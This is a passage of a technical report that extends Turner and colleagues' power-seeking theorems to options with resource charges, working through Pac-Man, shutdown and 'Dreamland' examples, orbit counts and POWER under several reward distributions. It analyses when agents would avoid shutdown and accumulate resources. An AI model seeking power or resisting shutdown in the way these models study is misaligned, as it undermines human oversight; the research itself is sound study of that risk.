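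Call the difference M(D′, r) − M(D, r) the smaller set's uncharged lead. If it is greater than δ, exchanging the task rewards still reverses the choice between the two sets:

M(D, φ·r) − δ ≥ M(D′, r) − δ > M(D, r) ≥ M(D′, φ·r) (worked out here).

The first and last steps follow from the uncharged copy argument, and the middle step uses the assumption about the lead. With the same fuel charge of 6 per step and task rewards of 10 for death, 3 for the apple and 0 for the cherry, death leads the apple by 7. After death and the apple exchange rewards, the apple is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and death is worth 3, so Pac-Man goes right. If the apple's reward had been 5, death's lead would have been 5. The apple would still be worth 4 after the exchange, but death would be worth 5, so Pac-Man would go left both before and after the exchange.

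Discounted rewards work the same way. Suppose the left has a corridor as long as the one on the right but with no charge, and each of the two moves on the right uses one unit of fuel, at a charge of 2 per unit. At γ = 0.9, the total discounted charge is 3.8, which gives δ = 0.38 per step.

| Rewards for death and the apple | Uncharged lead per step | Value of death after the exchange | Value of the apple after the exchange | Best move after the exchange |
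|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 0.81 | 32.4 | 36.7 | right |
| 4.4 and 4 | 0.324 | 32.4 | 31.84 | left |

Here the cherry and both corridors have zero reward.

This gives a weaker counting result. In every orbit of task rewards, the larger set is strictly better after the charge for at least as many rewards as those for which the smaller set's uncharged lead exceeds δ (worked out here). But the smaller set is also better after the charge when its uncharged lead is between −δ and δ, which includes cases where it was slightly worse before the charge. The swap argument doesn't pair these rewards with rewards that favor the larger set, so it can't guarantee a majority for either set.

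In the six cases at the start of this section, death wins four times, with uncharged leads of 5, 5, −5 and −5. All four leads are within 6 of zero, so the result does not guarantee survival any votes, though it gets two. The result is also far from exact for the uniform rewards. With δ = 0.5, death leads both fruits by more than 0.5 with probability 1/24, so survival must be strictly better with probability at least 1/24. The actual probability is 5/24. The number of rewards in the undecided band depends on the gaps between task rewards and has to be counted case by case.

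If the copies have different surcharges, let δ be the largest. The swap then reverses the choice whenever the smaller set's lead after all charges is greater than 2δ (worked out here). The factor is two because the surcharge can favor the smaller set by up to δ both before and after the swap. With a uniform surcharge, the lead after charges is the lead before charges plus δ, so this is the same condition as before.

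For the larger set to contain the best option overall, rather than just beat the smaller set D′, D′ must also lead every remaining option by at least δ after that option's own charge is subtracted. Suppose death is worth 10 to Pac-Man, the apple 2, the cherry 0, and another exit, which carries no charge, 8. Death leads the apple by 8, which is more than the surcharge of 6, but it leads the exit by only 2. If death and the apple exchange rewards, the apple is worth 4 after the surcharge and death is worth 2, so the exit becomes the best option.

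### The remaining assumptions

#### Other options that visit the same states

Theorem 6.13 requires only non-dominated options to avoid the states being compared. A charge can make a dominated option optimal, so this condition is no longer enough.

Suppose Pac-Man can rest at an apple, a fig or a pear at a charge of 1 per step, or shuttle between the apple and the fig without charge. The rewards 10, 9 and 0 can be assigned to the three fruits in six ways. If resting is also free, resting at each fruit is optimal in two of the six assignments. With the charge, resting at the pear is still optimal in two, but resting at the apple is optimal in only one, even though both carry the same charge. The difference arises because shuttling earns an average of 9.5 per step when the apple and the fig have the rewards 10 and 9, while resting earns at most 9 (worked out here). The conditions of the charged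 version of the theorem must therefore cover every option that the charge can make optimal.

Proposition 6.9 has a similar gap, because it treats actions with the same transition probabilities as equivalent even though their charges can differ. In the corridor example, suppose walking in uses one unit of fuel, while sprinting in and going left each use three. If later moves carry no charge, the options after sprinting have no higher a charge than the option after going left. Yet sprinting is never optimal, because walking has the same effect and uses less fuel, while going left is optimal for some rewards (worked out here). One repair is to discard the action with the higher charge from any two with the same effects before making the comparison.

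#### Strict majorities

Turner and colleagues' proof that the larger set sometimes has a strict majority requires that set's surplus option to be uniquely best for some rewards in the available range. The proof takes any reward function that makes this option best, then shrinks and shifts the rewards until they fit the range. With a fixed charge, shrinking the rewards can change which option is best.

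Suppose resting at the apple carries no charge and resting at the cherry carries a charge of 6. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1, the cherry is never worth choosing, and death and the apple are equally likely to be best under IID rewards. If they lie between 0 and 10, the cherry is sometimes best, so survival has the higher probability. A strict majority therefore also requires a range of task rewards wide enough that the surplus option is sometimes best despite its charge.

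#### Reward on states and bounded support

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) contrasts the state-based rewards of the 2021 theorems with its own setting of finite decision trees and an arbitrary utility function over final outcomes. In that setting, one can subtract the total charge from each outcome's utility if the outcome records how much the agent spent. One must still choose whether to permute the charge.

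A fixed charge preserves bounded support, the assumption that all rewards in a distribution lie within some finite range. A finite MDP has a largest possible charge per step, so bounded task rewards remain bounded after the charge. Turner and colleagues don't need this assumption for their results about which option is optimal, only for those about POWER, where it ensures that the average optimal value exists.

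The checklist refers to a charge that stays fixed while the task reward varies.

| Assumption | Status | Condition or repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward depends only on the state | Kept or repairable | Kept if every way into a state costs the same. Otherwise, split states or add a resource coordinate. |
| Permutations move the whole reward | Broken | Permute the task reward first, then subtract the charge. |
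| The larger set contains a copy of the smaller | Repairable | Require that no copy costs more than its original. With a uniform surcharge δ, the swap is sure to reverse only uncharged leads above δ. |
| Other options don't visit the states under comparison | Repairable | Check every option that the charge can make optimal, and treat actions as equivalent only if their prices match. |
| Bounded support, for POWER only | Kept | The charge per step is finite. |

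## Counting the reward functions that still favour keeping options

The swap argument is inconclusive when the smaller set's lead before the resource charge is within δ of zero. But if each option consists of staying in a single state, one can directly count the reward functions that favour each set, including those the swap argument leaves undecided.

### Pac-Man with a surcharge

Suppose the resource charge per step is δ higher for resting at either fruit than for being dead. Under average reward, the agent should go right if the better fruit's task reward exceeds the task reward for being dead by more than δ. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the two fruits and death in six ways, which form three pairs.

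| Reward for death | Number of assignments | Reward for the better fruit | Survival is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | never |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | if δ is below 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | if δ is below 10 |

Survival is therefore better under four of the six reward functions when δ is below 5, two when δ is between 5 and 10, and none when δ is above 10 (worked out here). When δ is exactly 5, survival is better under two, worse under two, and tied under the middle pair. A surcharge of 4.9 takes nearly half of the best available reward from Pac-Man but doesn't change the result for any reward function, while a surcharge of 5.1 makes survival worse under four of the six.

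Dividing the utilities by ten, to 1, 0.5 and 0, lowers the thresholds to 0.5 and 1. With a surcharge of 2, four of the six reward functions favour keeping options when the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, but all six favour death when the utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0.

This makes the uncharged theorem false under a fixed surcharge, because ≥most has to hold in every orbit. However small the surcharge, some agents care so little about the differences between outcomes that every reward function in their orbit favors death. The opposite claim, that most reward functions favor death, is also false, because multiplying the utilities by a large enough number restores the four-to-two majority for fruit. So with a fixed surcharge on both fruits, "most" holds in neither direction (worked out here).

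Ties between outcomes have the same effect without any rescaling. With no charge, utilities of 10, 10 and 0 give two ties and one case that favours survival. A charge of 0.01 on survival breaks both ties in favour of death, so two of the three cases now favour death.

### The near-tie rule

The same count applies when comparing one outcome without a surcharge (the free outcome) with n outcomes that each carry a surcharge of δ. Take n + 1 different task rewards, and let b be the highest. Each reward is assigned to the free outcome in 1/(n + 1) of the orbit.

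If the free outcome receives b, it wins. If it receives a lower reward r, then b belongs to one of the other outcomes, which is worth b − δ after the surcharge. The larger set is then strictly better exactly when r is below b − δ. How the other rewards are arranged makes no difference. So

larger set's share of the orbit = (number of outcomes with a reward more than δ below the best) ÷ (n + 1) (worked out here).

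Outcomes exactly δ below the best produce ties. Ignoring ties, the larger set keeps at least half the votes unless more than half of all outcomes, including the best, are within δ of the best.

The result depends heavily on how the rewards are spread. The table compares three reward functions over ten outcomes, one without a surcharge and nine with a surcharge of 2.5.

| Task rewards | Larger set's share without a charge | Share with δ = 2.5 |
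|---|---|---|
| 10, and nine values from 0 to 0.8 | 90% | 90% |
| 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 | 90% | 70% |
| Nine values from 9.2 to 10, and 0 | 90% | 10% |

All three have the same highest reward and the same number of options, so the theorems without charges give the same result for each. The first describes an agent with one goal that stands out from the rest. If that goal is any of the nine surcharged outcomes, reaching it is worth the 2.5 surcharge. The third describes an agent that is nearly indifferent between nine of the ten outcomes, so the outcome without a surcharge is almost always good enough.

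The rule also suggests a way to repair the theorem, which is to restrict Turner and Tadepalli's set of allowed parameters to reward functions for which at least half the outcomes are more than δ below the best. Permuting a reward function doesn't change the gaps between its values, so each orbit lies either wholly inside or wholly outside the set. Within the set, the larger group of outcomes wins or ties the vote in every orbit (worked out here). Unlike the original, the repaired theorem needs an assumption about how strongly the agent prefers its best outcomes.

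#### An agent that can survive and do nothing

Pac-Man cannot reach the outcome "death" by staying alive. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* considers a case where an agent that survives can bring about whatever would have happened after its destruction by doing nothing. Surviving then leaves open every outcome that death would lead to, and usually others, so without a charge no utility function makes survival worse than death.

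This guarantee fails at any positive surcharge. An agent that is charged δ for surviving and then produces the same outcome as its own death would have done better to die. That extra option is therefore never worth choosing, and the near-tie rule gives the same share as before (worked out here). Suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, and the survivor can also produce the outcome of death. Without a surcharge, four of the six ways to assign these utilities to outcomes favour survival, none favour death and two are ties. With a surcharge of 0.01, the two ties favour death instead.

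The same paper quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's remark that "cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable", which Gallow thought made some claims about the value of power too easy to establish. Under a resource charge, abilities are no longer cost-free, so the remark does not apply. The paper notes that an agent may still accept some cost or risk to obtain a larger set of options. For single outcomes, the near-tie rule gives the number of agents in an orbit that would accept a given cost.

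#### More than one free outcome

A machine might have two free resting places, such as "off" and "standby". Let there be k free outcomes and n surcharged ones, N = n + k in total, and let m be the number of outcomes within δ of the best, including the best itself. The larger set is strictly better only if none of these m outcomes is free. With distinct rewards and no gap exactly equal to δ, its share of the orbit is

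(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with k factors (worked out here).

With two free outcomes and three surcharged ones, the share of reward functions that favour keeping options is 3/5 = 60% when there is no charge. If the second-best outcome is within δ of the best and the third is not, the charge halves the share to 3/5 × 2/4 = 30%. With one free outcome and four surcharged ones, the same near-tie reduces the share only from 80% to 4/5 × 3/4 = 60%.

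The three-to-two ratio without the charge matches Turner and Tadepalli's conjecture for options of this kind when the smaller set has two members and the larger set has three. They did not prove the general version, which covers more complicated options.

#### Many options that are nearly alike

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* criticizes the counting approach with an example that uses a large group of similar options. The example replaces an agent's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every other part of the environment, and the theorems without resource charges imply that most reward functions favor entering Dreamland.

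The paper presents this as a dilemma. If the theorems describe what agents would do, designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the dream states are much the same and value them similarly, then we can infer little about its behavior from the number of states, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown also loses its support.

With a surcharge, the count depends on how similar the options are in value. Suppose Dreamland has 100 resting places, the only alternative is one ordinary room, and Dreamland carries a surcharge of 0.2 per step. The agent values the dream states at between 5 and 5.1 and the room at 4. Without the surcharge, the reward functions in the orbit favour Dreamland by 100 to 1. With it, they favour the room by 100 to 1, because Dreamland is worth the surcharge only when the room is assigned the reward of 4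 (this report's calculation).

This agent still goes to Dreamland, because 5.1 − 0.2 is more than 4, but only 1/101 of the reward functions in its orbit lead to that choice. The paper makes a related objection to the theorems without resource charges, which is that an agent maximizes its own values, not permutations of them. Orbit counts are useful only to an observer who thinks the permuted rewards were possible. An observer who knows that the agent will value all the dream states alike should exclude most of this orbit.

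### What a surcharge does to the n-to-one majority

Without a charge, Turner and Tadepalli's n-to-one majority means that the larger set is at least as good for n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in every orbit.

Turner and Tadepalli use an example from the 2021 paper, in which an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, with three places to stay between them. Turner and colleagues had shown that avoiding shutdown maximizes average reward for at least half of the reward functions in every orbit. The later theorem raises this bound to three quarters. Turner and Tadepalli add that in the full game of Pac-Man, perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes dying immediately average-optimal.

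With a surcharge of δ on the larger set, part of this result survives. Compare the two sets alone, and suppose the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one. In every orbit,

The number of reward functions for which the larger set is strictly better is at least n times the number for which the smaller set leads by more than δ without the charge. This bound was worked out for this report.

As before, exchanging rewards with any one copy reverses a lead above δ, and the n exchanges give n different reward functions.

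For single outcomes, the free outcome can lead by more than δ only if the best reward exceeds the second best by more than δ. If it does, this bound gives the full majority of n to one. Otherwise, the bound does not guarantee the larger set any votes, although the near-tie rule may still give it a large share.

Take just the shutdown state and the three places to stay, with task rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0.

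| Surcharge on staying active | Share of the orbit that favors staying active | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|
| below 4 | three quarters | 3 to 1 |
| between 4 and 7 | one half | 1 to 1 |
| between 7 and 10 | one quarter | 1 to 3 |
| above 10 | none | 0 to 1 |

No bound that depends only on n can replace the published one. If all rewards lie within δ of each other, every reward function counted favours the smaller set, whether there are 500 copies or a million.

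### Rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

An orbit count doesn't measure how common near-ties are, which requires a distribution over reward functions. Turner and colleagues often draw rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, which they call the maximum-entropy distribution. With this or any other IID distribution, the orbit count reduces to a single probability that a randomly drawn reward function favours keeping options.

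Let x be the reward of the free outcome. It is at least as good as the n others if each of their rewards is at most x + δ. This has probability (x + δ)ⁿ when x is below 1 − δ, and probability 1 when x is higher. Averaging over x gives

(1 − δⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1) + δ

for the probability that the free outcome is optimal. The larger set is therefore strictly better with probability

P = (1 − δ) − (1 − δⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1) (worked out here)

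for surcharges between 0 and 1. For n = 2 and δ = 0.5, this is the 5/24 found earlier for Pac-Man. The break-even surcharge in the table is the one at which P equals one half.

| Surcharged outcomes (n) | P at δ = 0 | P at δ = 0.1 | P at δ = 0.25 | P at δ = 0.5 | Break-even surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.281 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.422 | 0.208 | 0.168 |
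| 3 | 0.750 | 0.650 | 0.501 | 0.266 | 0.251 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.809 | 0.659 | 0.409 | 0.409 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.890 | 0.740 | 0.490 | 0.490 |

When n is large, P is almost exactly n/(n + 1) − δ, so each 0.01 of surcharge lowers the probability by about 0.01. This is also why the last two columns nearly agree.

The break-even surcharge never reaches 0.5, however many options the agent has. Even the best of a million outcomes can't be worth more than 1, so it is worth at most 1 − δ after the surcharge. The free outcome has a reward above 0.5 half the time. If δ is 0.5 or more, that alone is enough for it to win at least half the time. (The break-even charges for POWER are different, because POWER depends on how much an agent gains from its options as well as on which one is best.)

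Additional copies therefore eventually make little difference. Without a charge, the odds in favor of the larger set are n to one and grow without limit. With a surcharge of 0.1, P is always below 0.9, so the odds never reach nine to one. Suppose immediate death were one of a million possible outcomes and, without a charge, optimal for one agent in a million. A surcharge of 0.1 on all the other outcomes would make it optimal for about one agent in ten (this report's calculation).

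These probabilities also show that the n-copies bound greatly understates how often the larger set contains the best option. The bound guarantees votes only in orbits where the best reward is more than δ above the second best, which happens with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ⁺¹. With 100 surcharged outcomes and δ = 0.1, that is about one orbit in 42,000. Yet the larger set still contains the best option after the surcharge 89% of the time, because most of the other outcomes are far below the best even when the second best is not.

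#### Other distributions with a ceiling

A similar limit applies to any continuous reward distribution with a maximum. For independent rewards, the break-even surcharge is at most the distance from the median reward to the maximum, and it approaches that distance as n grows (worked out here). This happens because the best surcharged outcome's reward, before the surcharge, approaches the maximum, while the free outcome's reward is above the median half the time.

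Two distributions with the same range can have quite different limits. Squaring uniform rewards gives most outcomes low values, with a median of 0.25 and a limit of 0.75. Taking their square roots instead gives most outcomes high values, with a median of about 0.71 and a limit of only 0.29. As in the orbit counts, a surcharge has less effect when good outcomes are rare.

The result also depends on whether the rewards are independent. If an agent is certain to value all 100 resting places in Dreamland equally, the observer should draw one reward for the whole group. Dreamland then counts as a single outcome, so the n = 1 row of the table applies, and any positive surcharge makes the room more likely to be optimal.

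*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines "random agents", whose utilities can come from any distribution that meets three conditions. All permutations of a utility function must be equally likely, no region of possible utility functions may have probability zero, and an agent that values all outcomes equally must have probability zero. These conditions are enough to prove that a random agent is at least as likely to choose one set of lotteries as another if the first contains a relabelled version of the second.

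These three conditions are not enough when there is a surcharge. Suppose 99% of agents draw all their utilities independently from an interval of width δ/2, and the other 1% draw theirs from the whole range from 0 to 1. This distribution meets all three conditions, but no agent in the first group would accept a surcharge of δ for a different outcome, so at most 1% of agents choose the larger set, whatever its size (worked out here). A result for charged options therefore needs an assumption about how far apart the utilities are.

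### Rewards with no ceiling

If rewards can be arbitrarily high, enough additional options can justify any fixed surcharge δ. Whatever the free outcome's reward, each of the other outcomes has some chance of exceeding it by more than δ. With enough independent outcomes, at least one almost certainly will. The probability that the larger set is better therefore approaches 1 as the number of outcomes n grows, and the break-even surcharge grows without bound (worked out here).

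The exponential distribution allows an exact calculation. With a mean of 1, a reward exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, so high rewards are rare but have no upper limit. If the free outcome has reward x, the n others all fall below x + δ with probability (1 − e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ᵟ⁾)ⁿ. Averaging over x gives

P = 1 − eᵟ × [1 − (1 − e⁻ᵟ)ⁿ⁺¹]/(n + 1) (worked out here).

The break-even surcharge is close to ln(n + 1) − 0.47 for large n. For normally distributed rewards it also grows without limit, but more slowly, eventually in proportion to the square root of ln n. The table compares break-even surcharges for the three distributions. The figures for the normal distribution are numerical approximations for rewards with a standard deviation of 1.

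| Surcharged outcomes (n) | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, mean 1 | Normal, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0.456 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.251 | 0.785 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.409 | 1.88 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 0.490 | 4.14 | 2.50 |

The uniform distribution is narrower than the other two, which explains some of the difference. Its standard deviation is about 0.29, so its limit of 0.5 is about 1.7 standard deviations. The exponential distribution passes 1.7 standard deviations by n = 10, and the normal distribution passes it between n = 10 and n = 100.

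With only one surcharged outcome, the break-even surcharge is zero for all three. Before the surcharge, the two outcomes are equally likely to be better, so any positive surcharge makes the one without it more likely to be better, whether or not rewards have a ceiling.

For exponential rewards, the break-even surcharge has no upper limit, but the number of options needed to offset a surcharge rises steeply as the surcharge grows. At a surcharge of five times the average reward, the agent needs about 240 surcharged outcomes before the larger set is more likely than not to contain the best option. Raising the surcharge by one more average reward multiplies the required number by about 2.7.

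The surcharge's effect on the n-to-one odds also depends on the reward distribution. For exponential rewards and large n, a surcharge of δ multiplies the free outcome's chance of being optimal by about eᵟ. A surcharge of 1 therefore raises a chance of one in a million to about one in 368,000. Under uniform rewards, a surcharge of 0.1 raises the same chance to about one in ten.

The break-even surcharge depends on whether a single ceiling on rewards applies to all the agents an observer considers possible. It is not enough for each agent to have a highest utility of its own, which is always the case with finitely many outcomes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses this fact to rescale every utility function to the range from 0 to 1. Without a charge, nothing is lost. With one, rescaling an agent's utilities also divides its surcharge by the difference in utility between its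 best and worst outcomes. Under an exponential distribution, that difference tends to grow with the number of outcomes, so the rescaled surcharge shrinks.

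## Measuring POWER when resources cost something

The previous counts were about optimality, but Proposition 6.6 and half of Proposition 6.9 are about POWER. To extend those results to resources with a per-unit charge, we first have to decide whether POWER should include the charge.

### The measure without a charge

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an early version of the 2021 paper, describe power as the ability to achieve goals in general. They average a state's optimal value over a distribution of reward functions and then make two corrections. They subtract the reward of the current state, because the agent has no control over already being there. They also rescale the result, because the average would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1. In the general form of the 2021 paper,

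POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V\*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from s under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. Limits supply the values at γ = 0 and γ = 1.

In this example, rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Once dead, Pac-Man collects the same reward R at every step, so V\* is R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and rescaling gives R again. The POWER of death is therefore the average reward, 1/2. In the corridor, he can collect the better fruit's reward from the next step onward, so the corridor's POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. Turner and colleagues give the same two values for a terminal state and for a state with two places to settle. With n places to settle, all one step away, POWER is n/(n + 1).

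Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that for any IID rewards, POWER is at least the average reward and at most the expected maximum of one reward draw per state. When γ is strictly between 0 and 1 and rewards are continuous, a state's POWER equals the lower bound only if the agent has a single possible future from that state, and equals the upper bound only if the agent can reach every state in one step and stay in it.

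Delay also lowers POWER. Turner and colleagues compare a state that leads to three resting places after a one-step wait with a state that leads to two resting places immediately. Under uniform rewards, the first state has POWER (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 and the second has 2/3. The first state has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

### Leaving the charge out or putting it in

If we measure POWER without the charge, Proposition 6.6 still holds as published, because it depends only on the transitions and the task rewards. The charge changes only the probability that seeking POWER is optimal. With a surcharge of 0.25 per step on both fruits, the corridor still has POWER 2/3 and death still has 1/2, but the probability that going right is optimal falls from 0.67 to 0.42.

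The alternative is to average the agent's optimal value after subtracting the charge for resources. A scenario in the 2019 paper supports this version. An agent periodically receives a task from a known distribution, with as much free time as it needs between tasks. It does best to use that time to move to the state with the highest average optimal value. If the agent is charged for the resources it uses on each task, it should rank states by their average value after the charge. Otherwise it may wait in a state with many options whose charges are too high for them to be worth using.

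*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats an action's instrumental value as dependent on its costs, and holds that a comparison of two actions must include the costs of both. Unlike POWER, its formula assumes the agent follows the same continuation rule after either action. If that rule were "take the apple whenever possible", adding a cherry would not make the corridor more valuable. The cherry does count toward POWER, because there the agent can choose the best continuation for each reward function.

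An observer assessing how much an agent could do from a given state should measure POWER without the charge, since an option that incurs a charge is still available. To predict which state agents would rather be in, the observer should include the charge, which can change the ranking of states.

### Paying before the reward arrives

Replacing V\* in the definition of POWER with the best charged value, the maximum of f·r − cκ, includes the charge but goes wrong when γ is small.

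Suppose resting at either fruit uses one unit per step, and so does the move from the corridor to the fruit. The agent then pays c at every step, starting now, which comes to c/(1 − γ) in total. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives

charged POWER of the corridor = 2/3 − c/γ (worked out here).

At c = 0.1 this is 0.56 for γ = 0.9, 0.47 for γ = 0.5 and −0.33 for γ = 0.1. At γ = 0.01 it is −9.3, although no reward in the game exceeds 1 and no payment exceeds 0.1.

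The problem comes from the division by γ. Once we subtract the current state's reward, all remaining reward arrives at least one step later, so it is discounted by at least one factor of γ, which the division cancels. A charge paid at the moment of action has no such factor, so the division inflates it without bound as γ approaches 0. The published measure can't diverge like this. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous for all γ from 0 to 1, and their argument for the limits uses the fact that V\* − R(s) shrinks in proportion to γ. Turner shows that at γ = 0, POWER is the expected value of the best reward available in one step.

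The charged formula diverges only if every action in the state carries a charge. If one action is free, the value stays finite, but near γ = 0 the agent chooses only among free actions, however small the charges on the others (derived in this report).

Charging the agent on arrival avoids the problem. The agent pays c at the same time as it collects the reward of the state it enters, so each fruit is worth its task reward minus c, and

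charged POWER of the corridor = 2/3 − c for every γ (worked out here).

This charge is slightly smaller than the previous one because the agent incurs the same amount one step later. Raising the rate to c/γ to offset the delay, as in the earlier encoding, would bring back the divergence. The difference is small for far-sighted agents.

For a general option (f, κ), where κ is still the discounted resource use counted from the moment of action, charging on arrival gives

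charged POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × E[max over options of (f − e(s))·r/γ − cκ] (worked out here).

Another possible repair is to ignore the first payment. That would also give 2/3 − c for the corridor, but the measure would omit any one-off fee for the first move.

### How large a surcharge reverses the ranking

If death carries no charge and resting at a fruit carries a charge of c, the corridor has more charged POWER than death when 2/3 − c is above 1/2. The break-even charge is therefore 1/6, or about 0.167. The break-even charge for optimality is very close, at 0.168, but it is based on how often the better fruit beats death after the charge, while the one for POWER is based on their average rewards after the charge.

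Charged POWER nearly equals the probability that going right is optimal because the rewards are uniform. For any number y between 0 and 1, the probability that death's reward falls below y is y. The probability that going right is optimal therefore equals the average net reward of the better fruit, with negative values counted as zero. Charged POWER is the same average with the negative values left in. At a charge of 1/6, the better fruit is rarely worth less than the charge, so the two averages differ by about 0.0015 (calculated for this report).

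With exponential rewards of mean 1, POWER breaks even at a surcharge of 0.5 and optimality at 0.456. At a surcharge of 0.48, the corridor has more charged POWER than death, but going to the corridor is optimal less than half the time.

When all of a state's options carry the same surcharge δ per step, charged POWER is uncharged POWER minus δ. Subtracting a constant from every option lowers the maximum by that constant, so there is no need to count near-ties. A ranking therefore reverses exactly when the surcharge exceeds the original gap in POWER (worked out here).

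In the example with the one-step wait, suppose each of the three resting places carries a charge of 0.05, while the wait and the other two resting places are free. The state with three places then has more charged POWER only if γ is above 5/6, instead of 2/3. If the charge is above 1/12, the gap between 3/4 and 2/3, that state has less charged POWER at every γ (worked out here).

Turner's bounds on POWER also limit how large a surcharge can get before it reverses the ranking of two states. Under uniform rewards, every state has POWER of at least 1/2 and less than 1, so any two states differ in POWER by less than 1/2. A surcharge of 1/2 per step is therefore enough to rank a state with a million options below a dead end (worked out here).

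As with optimality, no general claim about "most" distributions holds under a fixed surcharge, because rescaling the rewards can reverse the ranking. The ranking in Proposition 6.6 still holds if no copy carries a higher charge than its original. This result needs one condition fewer than the optimality result, because POWER is defined over the options of one state at a time, so no outside option can interfere (worked out here).

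Turner proves that if every state can reach every other, all states have equal POWER at γ = 1. They remain equal after the charge, because the agent can travel from any state to the long-run option with the best net reward, and the charges from a single journey do not affect the long-run average (worked out here).

### More POWER does not mean more often optimal

Even without a charge, the action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In Appendix B of the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go north or north-east. When rewards are uniformly distributed and γ approaches 1, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. But going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for north-east.

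A simple map gives these numbers. In the northern state, the agent can stay forever or move to the north-eastern state, which leads to two more states where it can stay forever. From the north the agent can still settle in any of the three, so POWER is the average of the best of three reward draws. From the north-east it can settle in only two, so the northern state has more POWER. But for two-thirds of reward functions, one of those two is the best of the three, and the agent should go there without passing through the north, which would waste a step on a lower reward.

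A charge creates a second difference between the measures, because POWER depends on how much an agent gains and optimality only on whether it gains. Suppose each resting place in Pac-Man has a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0 otherwise. Death then has POWER 0.1. At least one fruit is worth 1 with probability 0.19, so the corridor has POWER 0.19 without a charge and 0.14 with a surcharge of 0.05, which is still more than death has. With the surcharge, however, going right is optimal only if death is worth 0 and some fruit is worth 1, which has probability 0.9 × 0.19, or about 0.17. For the other 83% of reward functions, walking into the ghost is optimal (worked out here).

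For most of those agents the surcharge only breaks a tie, but the few that want a fruit value it enough to keep the average high. A designer who knew only the charged POWER of the two states would therefore expect the wrong first move from most of these agents. The average gain is still useful as a measure of how much reward agents would give up, on average, for access to the corridor before they learned which reward function they had.

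### Buying options one unit at a time

So far the charge has applied to a fixed set of options. An agent that accumulates resources decides how many units to hold, and each unit can multiply the agent's options.

Suppose an agent can keep k memory cells powered at a charge of c per cell per step. Each cell stores a 0 or a 1, so k cells have 2ᵏ settings. The agent can reach any setting in one step and stay in it, each setting has its own independent reward, and the agent must choose k once and for all. Under uniform rewards,

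charged POWER = 2ᵏ/(2ᵏ + 1) − ck (worked out here).

The table also includes exponential rewards with mean 1, for which the average of the best of m draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

| Units held (k) | Options | Uniform, c = 0.05 | Uniform, c = 0.1 | Uniform, c = 0.2 | Exponential, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.500** | 1.000 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.617 | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.900 |
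| 2 | 4 | 0.700 | **0.600** | 0.400 | 0.883 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.739 | 0.589 | 0.289 | 0.918 |
| 4 | 16 | **0.741** | 0.541 | 0.141 | 0.981 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.720 | 0.470 | −0.030 | 1.058 |

With uniform rewards, the best number of units is four at a charge of 0.05, two at 0.1 and none at 0.2. The first unit raises uncharged POWER by 1/6, the second by 0.133 and the third by 0.089, and each later unit adds roughly half as much as the one before. The agent should stop when the next unit would add less than the charge c. The best number rises slowly as the charge falls, to six at 0.01 and nine at 0.001.

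Without a charge, POWER always rises with the number of units, but a per-unit charge can make additional units reduce it. At c = 0.05, an agent with ten units has 1,024 options and a charged POWER of 0.499, slightly less than an agent with none. This matters for the argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that results on instrumental convergence are more likely to predict the behavior of agents that can acquire absolute or near-absolute power. If rewards have a ceiling and every unit of control carries the same charge, the last steps towards absolute power add almost nothing but still incur the full charge.

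Exponential rewards reverse this pattern. The first unit adds 0.5 to uncharged POWER, the second 0.583 and the third 0.635, and the gain per unit keeps rising towards ln 2 (about 0.693). At a charge of 0.6 per unit, each of the first two units adds less than its charge, but every later unit adds more. Charged POWER is higher with five units than with none, and it then grows without limit. An agent that considered one unit at a time and bought it only if it added more than its charge would buy none.

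By this report's own calculation, the agent therefore does best by holding either as many units as it can or none. Every unit is worth the charge if the charge is below 0.5, and no unit is if it is above ln 2 (about 0.693). Between those values, a large enough holding beats holding nothing, but the number of units needed can be enormous. At a charge of 0.69, the agent would need about 135 units, which give it 2¹³⁵ options.

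The published results on POWER don't cover this case, because Turner and colleagues require rewards to have bounded support. The averages still exist, since each k gives finitely many options and exponential rewards have a finite mean. But the unlimited growth depends on rewards having no upper bound. If we cap rewards at 10, the best holding at a charge of 0.6 is 12 units, with 4,096 options and a charged POWER of about 1.52 (worked out here).

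## Charges on entry, on holding and on use

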